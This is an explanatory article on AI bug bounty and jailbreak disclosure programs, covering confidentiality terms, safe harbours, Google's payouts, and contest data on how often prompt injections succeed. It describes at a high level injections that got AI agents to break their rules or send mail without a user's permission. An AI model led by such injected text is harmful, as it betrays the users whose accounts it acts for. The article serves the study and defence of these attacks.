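Unlike Google's bounties, the private jailbreak programs require participants to keep their work confidential. OpenAI's April agreement covered prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, or to describe the classifiers, the models or the test questions.

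Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published biology jailbreak could help an attacker immediately, and a published set of questions would be useless as a test. Permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works is harder to justify, because without such reports outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how often its safeguards fail. The rule against disclosure also has no clear exception for jailbreaks that a participant knew before joining, so someone who plans to publish should settle that before joining.

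Anthropic supports publication under its public bounty but asks finders to wait for written confirmation before revealing even that a flaw exists. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation.

0DIN keeps reports confidential for two weeks while it validates them, and until publication if it buys them. It gives the maker of a flawed application up to 120 days to fix it. If it can't reach the maker after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days. It publishes a model flaw only once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. A jailbreak that keeps working could therefore stay secret indefinitely. The makers learn the full details only if they respond to 0DIN's notice and ask for them.

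### Who can promise not to sue

Security researchers often work under a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. They also have some protection from prosecution in the United States, where the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges against them under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop.

Researchers who test a model's behaviour have had less protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. A promise not to sue doesn't remove that threat, because a company can close an account without going to court.

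In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research that deals with both risks. A company that adopts it promises to take no legal action, to waive some restrictions in its terms of service, and to support a researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that adoption is optional and doesn't make jailbreaks eligible for payment.

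Anthropic's public policy has its own safe harbour, which applies if the company decides, in its "sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith. In its guidance, HackerOne recommends against leaving that decision to one side. The field for HackerOne's AI safe harbour is empty in both the May record of the policy and the record of Anthropic's earlier disclosure program, although the earlier program's record lists the older security safe harbour as adopted. An empty field may only mean that nobody set it. But someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak can't easily tell whether she is protected, because the policy offers protection for vulnerability research and puts jailbreaks out of scope. Accepted members of the biology program have a firmer position, since Anthropic gives them a model to attack.

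OpenAI encourages good-faith research on its disclosure page and puts the detailed rules on its bounty page. Microsoft has a separate legal safe harbour that applies to its bounties.

0DIN's terms contain no safe harbour, and even if they did, Mozilla couldn't stop another company from suing a researcher or closing her account. For example, 0DIN's list includes two versions of Grok, but X's terms forbid jailbreaking. A researcher who tested Grok through X could lose her account over a jailbreak that 0DIN pays her $500 for.

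## Payment and submission records: what the bounties have produced

Most people who report flaws earn far less than the maximum advertised reward. In the first year after Google began paying for flaws in its generative AI products, it received more than 140 reports and paid out just over $50,000, or about $360 per report. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, which Google described as similar to the rate across its other bounties.

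Payments have grown quickly since then, though much of the money has gone to researchers invited to special events. Automated reports have overwhelmed several bounty programs for conventional software, including one of Google's.

### What Google has paid for AI flaws

Google paid $17.1 million to 747 people across all its bounty programs in 2025, compared with $11.8 million to 660 people in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. AI flaws accounted for $890,000 of the 2025 total, or about 5%. The table covers most of Google's main programs, with amounts from SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026).

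| Area | Paid in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chrome | $3.7 million |
| Google Cloud | $3.57 million |
| Android and Google devices | $2.9 million |
| AI products | $890,000 |
| Abuse risks outside AI | $482,000 |
| Open-source software | $327,000 |

In its review of 2024, Google (2025) counted over 150 AI reports and $55,000 in rewards. A live hacking event for its language-model products also brought in 35 reports and cost Google $87,000. The AI total for 2025 is about six times those two amounts combined.

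Google calls these invitation-only events bugSWAT, and reports submitted at them earn much more than ordinary reports. The 2025 figures below come from Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and the averages include any reports that earned nothing.

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model products, 2024 | 35 | $87,000 | $2,500 |
| AI, Tokyo, April 2025 | 70 | $400,000 | $5,700 |
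| Cloud, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1,600,000 | $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| AI, Android, Cloud and others, Mexico City, October 2025 | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

The average in Tokyo was about 15 times the average for an AI report in the 2024 review. Google presumably invited people who had already found good flaws, so the difference doesn't prove that events make researchers more productive. The Tokyo event accounted for 45% of the AI bounty money paid in 2025, which shows that a small group can earn much of a year's bounties.

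The separate AI program, which opened that October, paid $390,000 by the end of the year according to heise online, or $350,000 according to TechRadar. If the higher figure is correct, only about $100,000 went to AI reports outside the new program and the Tokyo event in 2025. Some of the new program's money may also have gone to invited researchers, since AI was one of the subjects in Mexico City.

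Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google had paid over $430,000 in AI rewards by the time it opened the AI program. That total doesn't fit the later figures well, because subtracting the new program's $390,000 from $890,000 leaves $500,000 for 2025 alone. Google may have kept paying for older reports after October, or it may have left some event rewards out of the earlier total. Adding the published figures together could therefore count some payments twice or miss others. None of the totals separates image-based attacks from text-based ones.

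### Why a Chrome exploit earns more

Dolan-Gavitt's *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (October 2026) describes a Chrome exploit for which Google paid his company, XBOW, $250,000. XBOW sells automated security testing. The exploit was a "full chain", which combines several flaws so that a web page can run programs on a visitor's computer.

This was the first $250,000 award for a full chain under rules that Google introduced in April 2026. Google had already paid the same amount in 2025 for a flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer (SecurityWeek, 2025).

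XBOW's reward is more than eight times the $30,000 maximum for an AI report, but its chain needed three flaws, so it earned about $83,000 per flaw. The chain described in Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026) needed five flaws and earned $117,000, or about $23,000 per flaw. An excellent report of a single injection in Gmail could earn more than that.

The higher price for a full chain is reasonable because the chain gives the attacker control beyond the browser, while a hijacked assistant can usually reach only the accounts and devices connected to it. The difference in harm should shrink as assistants gain access to more accounts and devices. Google pays even more for the worst attacks on phones. Its top Android reward, raised to $1.5 million in 2026 according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), is 50 times the AI maximum.

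XBOW spent about $40,000 on calls to AI models for its Chrome exploit chain, according to ilSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* (2026). That left about $210,000 of the bounty before wages, but the same spending would have exceeded Google's maximum reward for any AI report.

XBOW built the chain in six days. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. The company's first submission had taken two months, so the six days don't include the time the team had already spent learning. XBOW also has a commercial interest in making the work look fast. Google's award is good evidence that the chain worked, but not that it took six days.

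Google has cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their former size but kept the full-chain maximum at $250,000, SecurityWeek (2026) reports. Google attributed the cuts to AI tools, which make it easier to produce detailed reports of little value. It still expects to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, so it is moving money towards flaws that are hard to find.

### How many attempts a success takes

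Payment records leave out nearly all failed attacks, because people rarely report an injection that didn't work. Prize contests are more informative, since the organisers can log every attempt.

In 2025, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition against 22 AI agents in 44 simulated scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection, and more than 60,000 of them got an agent to break its rules, according to the competition paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). That is a success rate of about 3.3%, or one success in 30 attempts. If every attempt had an independent chance of 1 in 30, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time:

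1 − (29/30)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.82

Real attempts aren't independent, because a participant who finds a working attack can reuse it on another agent, while someone with a bad idea may fail repeatedly. The average also combines weak and strong agents, so it can't predict how long one product would resist attack.

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest was closer to the EchoLeak case. Participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message without the user's permission. The contest collected 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants. Ravia described a shortage of real injections for training classifiers, and the organisers helped ease it by publishing the attacks.

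Someone seeking a bounty would probably succeed less often than once in 30 attempts. A contest entry succeeds when the model misbehaves in a simulation, but someone reporting to Google also has to get past the product's link filters and confirmation steps, then show that the attack could harm a victim.

### What a finder can expect to earn

A finder's average return per hour depends on four quantities. Let a be the chance that the company accepts a report as a valid flaw, d the chance that an accepted report duplicates an earlier one, R the reward, and H the hours of work per report, including searches that lead nowhere. Then

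return per hour = a × (1 − d) × R / H

The inputs below are assumptions for someone who looks for prompt injections in Google's products. The one-in-six chance of acceptance comes from Google's first year, although a report can lead to a change without earning money. The reward is close to the average at the Tokyo event. At ten minutes per attempt, 30 attempts would take 5 hours, leaving 35 hours for learning the product, trying ideas that fail and writing the report.

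(1/6) × 0.75 × $5,000 / 40 ≈ $16 per hour

The last column of the table shows how this result changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay the same.

| Input | Assumed value | Assumed range, worst to best | Return per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 1 in 6 | 5% to 50% | $5 to $47 |
| Chance of a duplicate | 25% | 60% to 10% | $8 to $19 |
| Reward | $5,000 | $500 to $30,000 | $2 to $94 |
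| Hours per report | 40 | 120 to 10 | $5 to $63 |

The reward affects the result most, but only because its range is so wide. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the chance of acceptance or halving the hours. The duplicate rate matters least here, though it could matter much more if many people ran the same tools on the same product.

A report that demonstrates mail theft is more likely to be accepted and also earns more. With a $15,000 reward and a 50% chance of acceptance, the return rises to about $141 per hour. A beginner with a weak demonstration may be near the bottom of the range for both reward and chance of acceptance.

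The average also does not show how often a finder earns nothing. Under the original assumptions, each report has a 12.5% chance of payment. After ten reports, or 400 hours of work, a finder still has a 26% chance of having earned nothing.

Chrome can pay better for people with the right skills. Calif's researchers worked part-time on their chain for three months. If that came to 500 hours in total, which is again an assumption, they earned $234 per hour. The comparison is biased towards Chrome because their project succeeded, whereas the AI example includes unpaid reports. Companies such as XBOW and Calif can also gain publicity and customers from a finding, so they may keep looking even when the expected reward is small.

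### Why automated reports are worth sending

The same formula explains why bounties receive so many bad reports. Suppose software writes one every six minutes, and the company accepts only 1% of them. With the other assumptions unchanged, the sender earns

0.01 × 0.75 × $5,000 / 0.1 = $375 per hour

If 90% of the accepted reports were duplicates, the return would still be $50 per hour. The burden of sorting through the reports falls on the company. Chrome's security team used to need between 5 and 30 minutes or more to triage a report, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). At that speed, engineers would spend between 8 and 50 hours or more finding the one valid report among 100.

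Small teams have the most trouble with AI-generated reports. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data, ended their bounty. They had received seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, said the decision was meant to "reduce the noise". Ending the bounty removes the financial reason to send bad reports, but also the reward for careful ones.

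Other programs have stopped too. The Internet Bug Bounty paused over AI-generated reports, according to ThaiCERT. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026), Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw but hasn't confirmed that automated reports were the reason.

In March, Google complained about hallucinated bugs and reports with little impact, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. On 1 October, it paused product-flaw reports in its open-source program and blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". In 2025, the program had rewarded 62 of 192 reports, or nearly a third, by heise online's count. Valid reports don't always earn rewards, so the two statements aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the quality of submissions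 fell sharply.

### What the pause did not cover

Google's AI program stayed open when the company paused its open-source bug bounty program. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) explains that the pause also didn't apply to open-source supply-chain reports, which concern weaknesses in how software is built and distributed. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, but Help Net Security quotes no commitment to reopen then.

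The pause could still affect the AI program, because Google encouraged finders to look for flaws covered by its other bounties. Some people who had been sending automated reports about open-source code may now try Gemini instead.

There is little direct evidence about the quality of AI reports. Google's announcement of the pause concerned only open-source software, and its figure of one useful AI report in six dates from 2024, before the surge. Most AI reports already led to no change then, so a low rate of useful reports today wouldn't by itself prove that automated submissions were responsible.

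Injection reports are probably harder to mass-produce than reports about open-source code. A model can generate a report of a claimed flaw from published code without running anything. To find a real injection in Gemini, software has to operate the product through test accounts and wait for its responses. Someone who doesn't care whether a report is true can still invent one without testing.

False injection reports may also take longer to reject. If a report claims that a file crashes a program, an engineer can open the file and see. If it claims that an injection works 10% of the time, the engineer would need 29 failed attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once if the claim were true:

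1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

Bad AI reports could therefore waste as much time as a larger number of bad code reports. OpenAI reduces this burden by requiring that an injection work at least half the time, so engineers need only five attempts to be equally confident that a qualifying attack would work at least once.

XBOW and Calif both used AI models for much of their work, and Google paid them well, so automated reports aren't necessarily low quality. By March 2026, Chrome had already received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025, which led Google to ask for flaws that its own tools weren't finding. Google now also uses an AI triage system that filters out spam and duplicates, tests the demonstration in each report, adds details such as severity, and sends the report to the right engineer. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours of developer time each month. Testing would be the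 difficult step for prompt injections, because a single failed test is weak evidence that an injection doesn't work.

### Whether paying for reports makes products safer

Google's first year of AI bounties looks like good value. One-sixth of the 140 reports, or about 23, led to changes, so Google paid roughly $2,100 in rewards per change. This figure excludes staff time spent on triage and repairs and treats all changes as equally useful, but preventing even a few thefts of private mail could justify the cost.

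It is harder to tell whether the remaining risk is falling. If Google received half as many injection reports next year, its products might have become safer, but finders might equally have moved to Chrome, where rewards are higher, or stopped because Google had rejected their earlier reports. A stricter filter could also discard valid reports.

A rise in the number of flaws fixed is no easier to interpret. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two recent versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update for March 2026 and 966 in the one for September, according to TechRadar. Both companies had better tools for finding existing flaws, and their products probably didn't become ten times worse within months.

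Duplicates could provide a better estimate than the number of reports. Suppose two groups search the same product independently, and one finds 20 flaws while the other finds 30. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations:

total flaws ≈ (20 × 30) / flaws found by both

If the two groups have 6 flaws in common, the estimated total is 100. They have found 44 different flaws between them, so about 56 remain. If they had 15 in common, the estimated total would be 40, and only about 5 would remain. A rising share of duplicates would therefore be encouraging, provided people kept searching just as hard.

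The estimate would probably be too low, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first. It would be even less reliable if both groups used the same AI model. The method also depends on recognising duplicates, so it would suit injections better than jailbreaks. Google's summary of its 2025 bounties gives the number of reports and payments but no duplicate rate.

Even a precise count would cover only the flaws in today's products, and new features can add flaws faster than bounties remove them. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 ways for a stranger's text to cause harm. If finders report 50 of them in a year, Google fixes them all, and new features add 60, the assistant ends the year with 1,010, even though every payment led to a repair.

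Google faces the same problem with Chrome, and it supplements bounties with measures that can block many flaws nobody has reported yet. It is replacing some error-prone parts of the browser with code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and has added MiraclePtr, which protects against flaws where a program uses memory it has already released. Developers have no equally dependable protection against prompt injection, but they can get part of the benefit by limiting what an assistant can do after it has read a stranger's text.

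A bounty can also pay people to test such protections. Google offers up to $250,000 for a MiraclePtr bypass, because a bypass could make many old flaws exploitable again. Google's AI bounty program has no equivalent category for a general bypass of Gemini's confirmation step or its classifier for injected instructions.
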